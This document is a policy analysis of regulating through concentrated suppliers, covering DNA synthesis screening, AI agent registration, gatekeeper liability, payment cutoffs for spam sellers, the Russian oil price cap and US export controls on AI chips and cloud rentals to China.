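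The proposal to mandate screening and recordkeeping for nucleic acid synthesis has unusually wide support. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour in June 2026, alongside DNA manufacturers and security experts. The foundation was one of the letter's organisers. The AI companies' support is less surprising than the manufacturers', because the rule would apply to an industry other than their own. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

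There is less public evidence about how well screening works. In a study that *Science* published in October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft tested four screening programs on hazardous protein sequences that AI had altered, and the programs missed many of them. After updates, the programs caught about 97 percent, on average, of the sequences that seemed most likely to work. The researchers never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. They also didn't test whether a supplier's staff act on a warning.

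Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity research that also helped to pay for the novice trial, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that policies and disclosures should leave a criminal unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That uncertainty is a kind of friction, but keeping it means the public can't see which suppliers do badly.

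### Identifying AI agents and slowing them down

An AI agent takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out by sending emails, buying things or signing contracts. In mid-2025, OpenAI's agent Operator couldn't buy groceries until its user had typed in a name and card number. Waiting for the user slowed the agent down, but the shop knew from those details whom to hold responsible. Developers want agents that can work for days without such interruptions. If one of these agents cheats a supplier, the supplier may not know whom to sue.

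*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes requiring AI agents to register, as companies do, so that anyone who deals with one can find the person or business responsible for it. Businesses and people trading with an agent would also have to check its registration, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work. If an agent broke the law, the government could cancel its registration, and nobody could then lawfully do business with it.

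She made a similar proposal for frontier models in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would register each model with the government, disclosing in confidence its size, its training data and what they knew about its risks. Commercial buyers would have to verify the registration, perhaps each time their software used the model. China already registers algorithms and chatbots.

An automatic registration check would burden honest users very little, while an unregistered agent could lose nearly all its customers. Most friction burdens honest users much more for the same effect on violators. The check would also support liability, since a victim who can identify the responsible party is more likely to be compensated. But the scheme needs a stated rule for every business that deals with agents, and someone has to build the checking technology. Hadfield leaves open whether a business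 that downloads a model for its own internal use should have to check its registration.

Registration wouldn't slow a lawful agent, but some dangers come from speed alone. Tomašev and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents may soon trade with one another faster than people can supervise. They ask how separate this trade should be from the human economy, so that a crash in one doesn't spread to the other. One option is a fixed delay on large payments between the two. Like IEX's coil of cable, it wouldn't require anyone to define a bad trade. A company that added the delay alone would probably lose customers to faster rivals, just as a DNA supplier that screens orders can lose business to one that doesn't.

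## How does control of a supplier govern those who depend on it?

A government can require the companies that make DNA to screen their orders, so it doesn't have to find every biologist who might misuse DNA. Most biologists will accept the screening because making long sequences themselves would be harder. If 20 companies supplied 50,000 laboratories, the government would have to inspect only the 20 companies. Governments use employers in the same way when they require them to withhold tax from employees' pay.

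Friction makes an act harder for everyone who attempts it. Control of a supplier adds the threat that users who break the conditions will lose the supply. Users obey if losing the supply would be worse for them than meeting the conditions.

### How much a user will put up with

Suppose a manufacturer spends $1 billion a year on a component, and the regulator controls everyone who makes it. A substitute from abroad costs 40 percent more and would require a $500 million redesign of the manufacturer's product. Over three years, losing the component would cost the manufacturer $1.7 billion, including $1.2 billion in higher prices. The manufacturer will therefore obey any condition that costs it less than $1.7 billion over those years.

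In symbols, *S* is yearly spending on the input, *g* the extra cost of the substitute as a fraction, *T* the number of years and *K* the cost of adopting the substitute. The user obeys if the condition costs less than

*T* × *g* × *S* + *K*.

This assumes the manufacturer can switch overnight. If the redesign took six months, and the manufacturer lost $200 million of profit each month without the component, the total would rise to $2.7 billion ($1.2 billion of lost profit, $500 million for the redesign and $1 billion in higher prices over the remaining two and a half years). Inputs that take a long time to replace give a regulator much more leverage than their price suggests.

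A regulator has more leverage when supply is concentrated, because buyers have fewer easy alternatives. If one company outside the regulator's reach sold the same component for 5 percent more, and the manufacturer could use it without a redesign, the manufacturer would obey only conditions that cost less than the extra $150 million it would pay to switch. A single uncontrolled supplier can remove most of the regulator's leverage if it can make enough for every buyer.

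The supplier must also be able to see how customers use what they buy. If the supplier noticed only half of all violations, the manufacturer's expected loss from cheating would fall from $1.7 billion to $850 million. A bank can see who pays its client and how much, but a steel mill may not know whether its girders end up in a hospital or a munitions plant.

A regulator's leverage over a manufacturer tends to shrink with use. Suppose the manufacturer has already paid to redesign its product around a substitute component, and growing sales have brought the substitute's price to within 10 percent of the original's. Losing the original component would now cost the manufacturer only $300 million over three years, so the regulator has lost more than four-fifths of its leverage.

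A user who plans far enough ahead may switch suppliers even when the condition looks bearable. A condition costing $300 million a year adds up to $900 million over three years, well below the $1.7 billion cost of switching. Over ten years it adds up to $3 billion, while switching would cost about $1.5 billion, including the redesign, if the substitute's price soon fell to within 10 percent of the original's. A government that wants its companies to escape foreign conditions can also pay for the redesign, which worries American officials who restrict AI chip exports.

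### Making gatekeepers responsible

A supplier needs a reason to enforce a regulator's conditions against its paying customers, and liability can be one. Legal scholars call a third party that can stop misconduct by withholding its help a gatekeeper. The classic analysis, Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), asks when the law should penalise third parties for failing to prevent wrongs that they don't commit and profit little from.

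*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) sets out Kraakman's four conditions. First, the misconduct must be serious, and the penalties the state could realistically impose on the wrongdoer must be too weak to deter it. Second, gatekeepers must not have enough reason of their own to step in. Third, they must be able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably, even if wrongdoers look for another gatekeeper. Fourth, the law must be able to get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also took into account the harm to innocent people whose dealings with the gatekeeper become slower or less private.

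A gatekeeper's reliability depends partly on its leverage over the client. An accountant who refuses to sign false accounts does not prevent the fraud if the client can easily hire a less scrupulous one. The cost of detection depends partly on the gatekeeper's role. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report misconduct, from bouncers, who turn away clients showing simple warning signs, and chaperones, who watch over a client during a long relationship. A DNA supplier can act as a bouncer fairly cheaply. A chaperone has to understand the client's business, as an auditor or company lawyer already does.

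Gatekeepers can respond to liability by avoiding knowledge of what their customers do. Zittrain describes two American cases about defamatory messages that customers had posted on online services. CompuServe escaped liability in 1991 because the court believed, wrongly, that it couldn't screen what its customers uploaded. Prodigy lost in 1995 because it did screen messages, to keep its service suitable for families, and the court treated it like a newspaper. The rulings gave other services a reason to stop screening. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year with Section 230, the law that OpenAI now cites in its defence.

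*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a remedy for this "head-in-the-sand" approach. Gatekeepers would have to report suspicions to a regulator early in a transaction, even without proof of wrongdoing. This would make it harder for them to claim ignorance and leave less time for loyalty to a client to influence them.

Making gatekeepers strictly liable causes the opposite problem. Zittrain cites Assaf Hamdani's argument that it would make online gatekeepers too cautious. A service that earns a few dollars from a customer but might owe thousands for what that customer posts will turn away many honest people, much as the polymer makers abandoned patients who needed implants.

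Regulators can also order companies to police their business partners through contracts. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes rules that require a firm to reserve the right to inspect third parties and to punish any that break the law. Van Loo thinks this approach is promising for agencies with small budgets, but warns that poorly designed rules would leave the enforcing firms unaccountable. In *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, Laidlaw (2010) objects that earlier work treated the people subject to a gatekeeper's control only as possible wrongdoers and neglected their rights, an omission that matters most when officials pressure a gatekeeper to silence someone.

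### Cutting off spammers' payments

Research on shops advertised through spam email showed unusually clearly which suppliers a business depends on. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, traced the shops behind them and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Every shop needed a web address, a computer to host its site and a bank to accept card payments.

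| What the shop needs | Share handled by the largest provider | What a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Almost 40 percent | Often less than $1 |
| Hosting | Just over 10 percent | From about $30 a month, available on demand |
| Bank for card payments | Over 60 percent | Several days or weeks of checks |

Three banks handled payment for over 95 percent of the goods that spam advertised. Thousands of other banks existed, but few would knowingly accept shops that sold through spam. The supply of web addresses was also fairly concentrated, but this gave anti-spam groups little leverage because shops could easily replace their addresses.

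Levchenko and colleagues doubted that anyone could quickly pressure the banks directly, since the banks were in places such as Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts. But those banks depended on the Visa and Mastercard networks, which Western customers used to pay. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on sales of medicines and counterfeits, and the White House helped arrange a faster way for brand owners to complain. A brand owner would make a test purchase for a few tens of dollars. The card network would then identify the shop's bank and threaten it with fines unless it acted.

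*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked 40 of these selling operations over two years. In nearly all cases, a shop stopped using an account within a month of a complaint against it. What the sellers did next varied, and the table shows where their next successful sale went.

| | Same bank | Different bank | No further sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
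| Medicines, after a complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, after a complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints forced most sellers to switch banks, which was expensive. Banks withheld part of a risky client's revenue for months in case customers demanded refunds, and a seller who lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million. But there is no sign that complaints made medicine sellers more likely to stop selling altogether.

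The pirated software trade collapsed, at least among sellers who relied on cards. One large software company had complained about every seller it could find, and complained again whenever one opened a new account. Sellers wrote on a Russian-language forum that the business was finished. The numbers in the table are too small to prove much by themselves, and a Latvian bank that several of these sellers used failed at about the same time for unrelated reasons. The sellers' messages blaming the collapse on payment problems are stronger evidence.

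The sellers who survived made themselves harder to detect. Two software sellers removed the complaining company's products from their shops, so it no longer had grounds to complain. In 2010, about 90 percent of payments for medicines carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 nearly 70 percent carried a false one, such as the code for groceries or cosmetics. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Some medicine sellers began asking new customers for identity documents to keep out investigators making test purchases. This friction mainly affected their own customers, and one advertiser complained that only about a tenth of his orders now went through.

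These defences became a business. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment companies that specialised in serving counterfeiters and shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. The trade in fake luxury goods also moved to stronger banks. Simonite's *Spam Trail Leads to China's Three Largest Banks* (2016) reports that McCoy made 300 purchases of such goods and that those three banks handled 97 percent of them.

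Payments for fake luxury goods were thus about as concentrated as spam payments had been in 2010, but the banks were much larger. A card network can credibly threaten to expel a small Latvian bank, but probably not the largest banks in China. American courts had trouble even getting information from the Chinese banks. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that records from one Shanghai account had once helped lawyers break up a network that sent dangerous counterfeit diabetes test kits to 600 American pharmacies. But by 2015 Chinese banks were enforcing their secrecy rules more strictly.

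### Weaponised interdependence

Governments exert this kind of control over one another, as Visa did over the banks. Farrell and Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks tend to grow unevenly, so that most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state that controls a hub can deny an adversary access to the network (the "chokepoint effect") and collect information from everything that passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in the network.

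Governments have used SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, both to monitor payments and to cut banks off. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed its records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, after pressure from Washington, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

According to Farrell and Newman, a state can use a hub on its territory to control others only if it has effective legal authority over the hub, and domestic institutions and norms that let it exercise that authority. The United States, for example, could watch much of the world's internet traffic but had neither the legal means nor the political tradition to cut other countries off. In the luxury counterfeits case, the United States lacked authority over the banks, which were under Chinese jurisdiction.

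The two effects also work against each other. Watching users quietly gives them little reason to leave a network, but cutting one off warns the others. Russia began building its own payment messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians proposed expelling it from SWIFT, and China launched one for payments in its own currency the following year. Both are much smaller than SWIFT, but Western governments can neither block nor easily observe the payments they carry.

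### The price cap on Russian oil

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia tried to use shipping insurance to cap the price of Russian oil. They wanted Russia to earn less from its oil after it invaded Ukraine, but they also wanted to keep that oil on the market so that prices didn't rise everywhere. They let their insurers, shipowners and brokers serve tankers taking Russian crude to other countries only if the oil sold for $60 a barrel or less.

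A group of twelve mutual insurers, most of them based in coalition countries, covered about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims such as oil spills. Russia could not immediately replace them, because major ports admit only insured tankers. The weak point was that insurers took no part in the sale and couldn't observe the price, so they relied on traders' written promises that they had respected the price cap. A dishonest trader could write $60 on the invoice and recover the difference by overcharging for freight.

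At first the measures seemed to work. Urals, Russia's main export crude, averaged about $50 a barrel in January 2023, over $30 less than Brent, the international benchmark. Russia's state revenue from oil and gas fell by about a quarter that year. But the EU stopped importing most Russian crude on the day the cap began, so Russia would have had to offer Indian refiners large discounts even without the cap. World oil prices were also lower than in 2022. These figures can't separate the effect of the cap from the effect of the embargo.

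By July 2023 Urals crude was selling above $60 a barrel. Russia and traders working with it had bought old tankers and insured them elsewhere, often with companies that may not be able to pay for a large spill. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated that this "shadow fleet" carried 2.4 million barrels a day in June 2022 and 4.1 million two years later, or about 70 percent of Russia's seaborne oil exports. It also estimated that Russia had invested about $10 billion in the fleet. The institute is Ukrainian and wants stricter sanctions, but commercial ship trackers also found that the fleet grew rapidly.

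Ten billion dollars is a large investment, but 4.1 million barrels a day is about 1.5 billion barrels a year. If using the fleet let Russia charge $10 more per barrel, the investment would pay for itself in eight months. Some of the fleet already existed in 2022, partly because earlier sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had created demand for tankers that operate without Western services.

Western services remained attractive when complying with the price cap cost little. In spring 2025 the price of Urals crude fell below the $60 cap, and some Greek shipowners returned to the Russian trade. That September, the EU and Britain lowered their cap to $47.60 without the United States. A lower cap reduces Russia's revenue from each barrel it covers, but it also increases the reward for avoiding Western ships.

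Governments responded to the shadow fleet by blacklisting tankers one at a time. The EU had listed nearly 600 by the end of 2025. Blacklisting can make a ship hard to use, but officials must find and investigate each vessel, work that controlling a dozen insurers was supposed to spare them.

### When everyone's supplier fails

Dependence on a few suppliers is dangerous when one of them makes a mistake. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. These organisations had little in common except a supplier, and few could have inspected the update before it arrived.

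An attack on a hub can spread just as widely. Change Healthcare processes about 15 billion medical transactions a year in the United States, including insurance claims and prescriptions. In February 2024 criminals broke in through a remote login that didn't require a second proof of identity. The company shut down its systems, and 94 percent of hospitals in an American Hospital Association survey reported financial damage. The data that makes a hub useful to investigators is equally useful to thieves, and the attackers also stole data on about 190 million people.

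The same concentration would have made prevention easier, because a regulator could have protected all those patients by enforcing one login rule at one company. But a regulator that relies on a hub can also spread its own errors, since a badly chosen rule affects every user at once.

Backup suppliers reduce the danger of a shared failure, but they also reduce the regulator's leverage. If the manufacturer in the earlier example spent the $500 million in advance to keep its substitute ready, it could keep working through an outage, but it would comply only with conditions costing less than $1.2 billion, instead of $1.7 billion.

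## Have controls on AI chips and cloud computing changed what developers do?

Frontier developers depend on a few companies for the chips that train and run their models. Since October 2022, the American government has used that dependency to limit what AI developers in China can do. It acted for national security rather than to make models safer, but the controls are the largest trial so far of governing AI developers through their suppliers.

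### From lithography machines to cloud computing

Making an AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make chips designed by Nvidia and others. The finished product combines the processor with very fast memory. Data centre owners install the chips by the thousand, and many rent them out as cloud computing.

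| Stage | Main suppliers | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90 percent |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly all |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (US), ahead of Google, AMD and Amazon | Probably over half for Nvidia |
| Data centres and cloud computing | American companies | 80 percent of AI computing power |

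The last figure comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI. American cloud companies account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022, and researchers use the unit to add up chips of different strengths. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

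Sastry, Heim and co-authors argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can easily copy data or an algorithm, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Regulators can count chips and measure their performance, large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, and very few companies make the equipment. Governments could therefore use computing power to see who is building advanced models, direct resources and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues also warned that such controls could threaten privacy or concentrate power, and that they would miss dangerous models that need little computing power.

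### Chips designed to fit the limits

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage.

BIS scores each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the number of bits in each operation. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second and kept selling. Its H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but needed no licence because of its slower connections.

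BIS removed the connection test in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only about 2,400 but had very fast memory, so it was poor at training models but good at running them. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese buyers legally received roughly one million Nvidia chips in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, reportedly produced 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

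The redesigned chips changed how some developers worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its technical report describes software that kept the chips computing while data moved over the slower connections between them. DeepSeek might have written such software anyway, since it also cut costs.

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that extended BIS's controls up the supply chain to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. A Chinese company that can make processors still needs this memory to finish an AI chip.

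### Licences granted and withdrawn

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide. Close allies could have bought freely, while most other countries would have faced a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips unless buyers met strict security requirements. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS repealed it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the repeal also removed the control on model weights.

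Policy on individual chips changed just as often. BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. The Chinese government then restricted imports itself. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and in January BIS began considering applications case by case. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the policy could let China import up to one million chips, which would have about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make that year.

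Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that another 600,000 were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October, which would come to $4,000 a chip. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Washington still bans exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

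Chinese developers could not know which American chips they would be able to buy a few months later. That uncertainty gave them a reason to look for alternatives even while sales were legal.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can rent chips that they can't buy. Until November 2026 this was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company was headquartered in China. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

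Nobody has published a reliable total for how much US cloud compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a wide range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that the US government could not enforce its existing policies without identity checks on cloud customers or a similar measure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a version of these checks on 19 November 2026. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a foreign data centre will use them to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters in China, Macau or another listed country. The threshold for a significant volume is a combined score of 12 million, or about 750 H100s. A data centre that later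 takes on such a customer needs a licence for the chips it already has. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

The exporter has to obtain records showing how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the data centre won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. An exporter therefore gains nothing by staying ignorant about its customers, and a data centre that refuses to answer will struggle to buy chips.

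The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files reports. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers and stay under the limit at all three. The developer would struggle to train one large model across them but could easily run separate experiments. The rule also covers exports and transfers of chips, not rentals, so it does not seem to apply to chips that never left the United States.

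### Bills on location and remote access

Congress was considering four relevant bills in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Kasanmascheff (2026) describes the fourth in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

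| Bill | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; limits remote access | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to verify where exported chips are | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Tightens limits on chipmaking tools, including those from ASML | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
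| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department require licences for renting computing power | Passed by the House only |

One way to verify a chip's location is to have a trusted computer send it a message and time the reply, which only that chip can produce. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre-optic cable, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could therefore detect whether a chip had moved to Hong Kong, about 2,500 kilometres away.

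In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him tracking was feasible. He has nothing in writing. But on 30 November Nvidia said it would require companies that rent out its chips abroad to install software that can report the chips' location for American audits.

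The Chip Security Act would also let the Commerce Department rely on periodic inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Supermicro did something similar, showing auditors substitute servers with labels from machines that had gone elsewhere.

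### How many chips got through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate's 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the scale of chip smuggling in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The first method gave 530,000 and the second 700,000. The two figures are not fully independent, because both probably include some of the same chips. Epoch also had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

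The alleged smuggling cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of that. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say an intermediary bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, but they specify only about $510 million worth that went on to China. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's auditors at first could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch's estimated range allows for the possibility that none of these chips reached China.

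Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling but doesn't establish the amount. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The consultancy SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate than Epoch's. It claims that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, perhaps 1.5 million chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, but it has not published a count. The non-profit C4ADS could identify only $13.4 million of diverted shipments in trade records, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. That figure is low mainly because smugglers declare little of what they carry.

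Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, many Chinese developers responded to the controls by switching suppliers instead of changing their plans.

Developers who obtained smuggled chips still paid more for them, and at twice the price a budget buys half as many. Epoch notes that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that black-market prices had recently doubled.

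### What Chinese developers say they lack

Chinese chips have not replaced the restricted ones. In testimony for the Hudson Institute, David Feith, who favours strict controls, cites estimates that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as the United States. Expansión reports that only two of 22 notable models developed in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory probably limits Huawei more than its ability to make processors does, which suggests that the December 2024 rule had some effect.

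Feith adds that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have acknowledged shortages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek said the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. These statements are more persuasive than an American official's would be, since a company gains little by telling customers that its model falls short. But American developers complain of shortages too, so export controls don't account for all of the Chinese shortage.

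### Why the lag of open models doesn't settle it

Many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from China. Epoch has estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, and the UK AI Security Institute has put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Critics of the controls can point out that a four-month gap is small after years of restrictions.

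We can't tell from the four-month lag alone how much the controls slowed Chinese developers, because we don't know how large the lag would have been without the controls. The controls delayed these developers by four months if they would otherwise have drawn level, but had no effect on the lag if they would have been four months behind anyway.

Following is also easier than leading. A developer can read published methods, learn from a competitor's released model which approaches work, and train its own model on the competitor's answers. A developer with a large disadvantage in chips can therefore still be only a short time behind. Because Chinese developers have had smuggled, rented and redesigned chips throughout, we can't tell from their results what would happen if the controls had no gaps.

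Test scores also leave out much of what computing power makes possible. Two companies may have models with the same score, while one can serve 100 million customers and run hundreds of experiments at once and the other can do neither. Comparing open and closed models is also different from comparing Chinese and American ones, because some American companies publish weights and some Chinese companies keep their best models private. A change in either policy would change the lag even if the supply of chips stayed the same.

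### Holding rivals back or speeding up substitutes

The best evidence that the controls work is the gap in computing power between the United States and China. The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how developers use the newest American chips. The first estimate unrealistically assumes perfect enforcement, but even imperfectly enforced controls have left Chinese companies with a small and shrinking share of the world's AI chips. Their willingness to pay double for smuggled chips suggests that they have no good substitute.

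The opposing argument is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a large home market without their strongest competitor, which no subsidy could have done. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in 2025 for this reason, although he also had sales to protect. On this view, the controls cause a temporary delay at the risk of making China's chip industry permanently independent of American technology. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s fits this argument, since it gave up useful chips to protect its own manufacturers.

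China had been paying companies to replace foreign chips for years before 2022, however, so the controls are not the only reason for the substitutes. Market share is also a poor measure of computing power. A Chinese company can win 41 percent of a market that lacks the strongest chips and still produce very little computing power by world standards. The limits on lithography machines and memory make it harder for a company with that share to make better chips.

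The controls may slow Chinese developers at first and still lead to a stronger rival industry later. So far they seem to have deprived those developers of much more computing power than new Chinese chips have supplied. Whether the delay is worth strengthening a rival depends on how soon Chinese chips catch up and how much the delay matters in the meantime, both of which are unknown.

### Could the same lever enforce safety at home?

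American export law doesn't cover chips that American companies sell to American developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, came closest to a domestic equivalent. It required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters, but placed no conditions on the supply of chips.

A law could, for example, forbid cloud companies from supplying more than a set amount of computing power to any developer without a current safety audit and liability insurance. The threat of losing its data centres would be serious for a frontier developer, because it could not quickly replace them while chips are scarce. Such a law would also be harder to escape by moving abroad than most American laws, because the United States controls exports of the chips.

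Conditions on the supply of chips and cloud computing are weakest where the supplier and the developer are the same company. Google designs its own AI chips and trains its models on them, so the government would have to apply the condition further up the supply chain, to TSMC or to Broadcom, which helps make the chips. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers that they also supply, so they would have a reason to be lenient unless the law made them liable.

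A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and can often tell whether the customer is training a model or running one. It can't easily tell whether the customer tested the model honestly. Controls on computing power are therefore much better suited to enforcing requirements that an outsider can check, such as holding insurance or passing an audit, than to enforcing a requirement that the model be safe.

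### Capability that needs fewer chips

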